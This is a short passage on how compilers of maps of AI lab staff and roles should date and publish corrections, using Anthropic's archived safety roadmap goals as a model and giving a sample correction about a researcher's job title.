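Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a good model for corrections. It archives safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed, with the original wording of each goal and the date Anthropic set it. One goal, to build better internal testing of the company's safeguards, is listed as completed on 6 October 2026 and removed from the main roadmap on 19 October. Anyone who read the main roadmap between those dates can use the archive to find out why the goal still appeared open.

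A map needs the same two dates, one for when the lab changed and one for when the entry was updated. It should also distinguish claims that were always wrong from those that were once true. If Leike gets a new manager in January, the entry for May 2024 was correct, and the compiler only needs to add an end date. If the TechCrunch source was wrong, the compiler needs to correct the entry and everything that relied on it.

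A correction could read: "5 December 2026: we listed Evan Hubinger as head of safety at Anthropic, relying on a newsletter headline. Two other reports call him alignment science lead. We have changed the title and removed the line from Jacob Coxon to him." That is enough detail for a reader who saved the old map to correct it. People who copied the old entry into a wiki or an article probably won't look at the map again, so the compiler should write to them.
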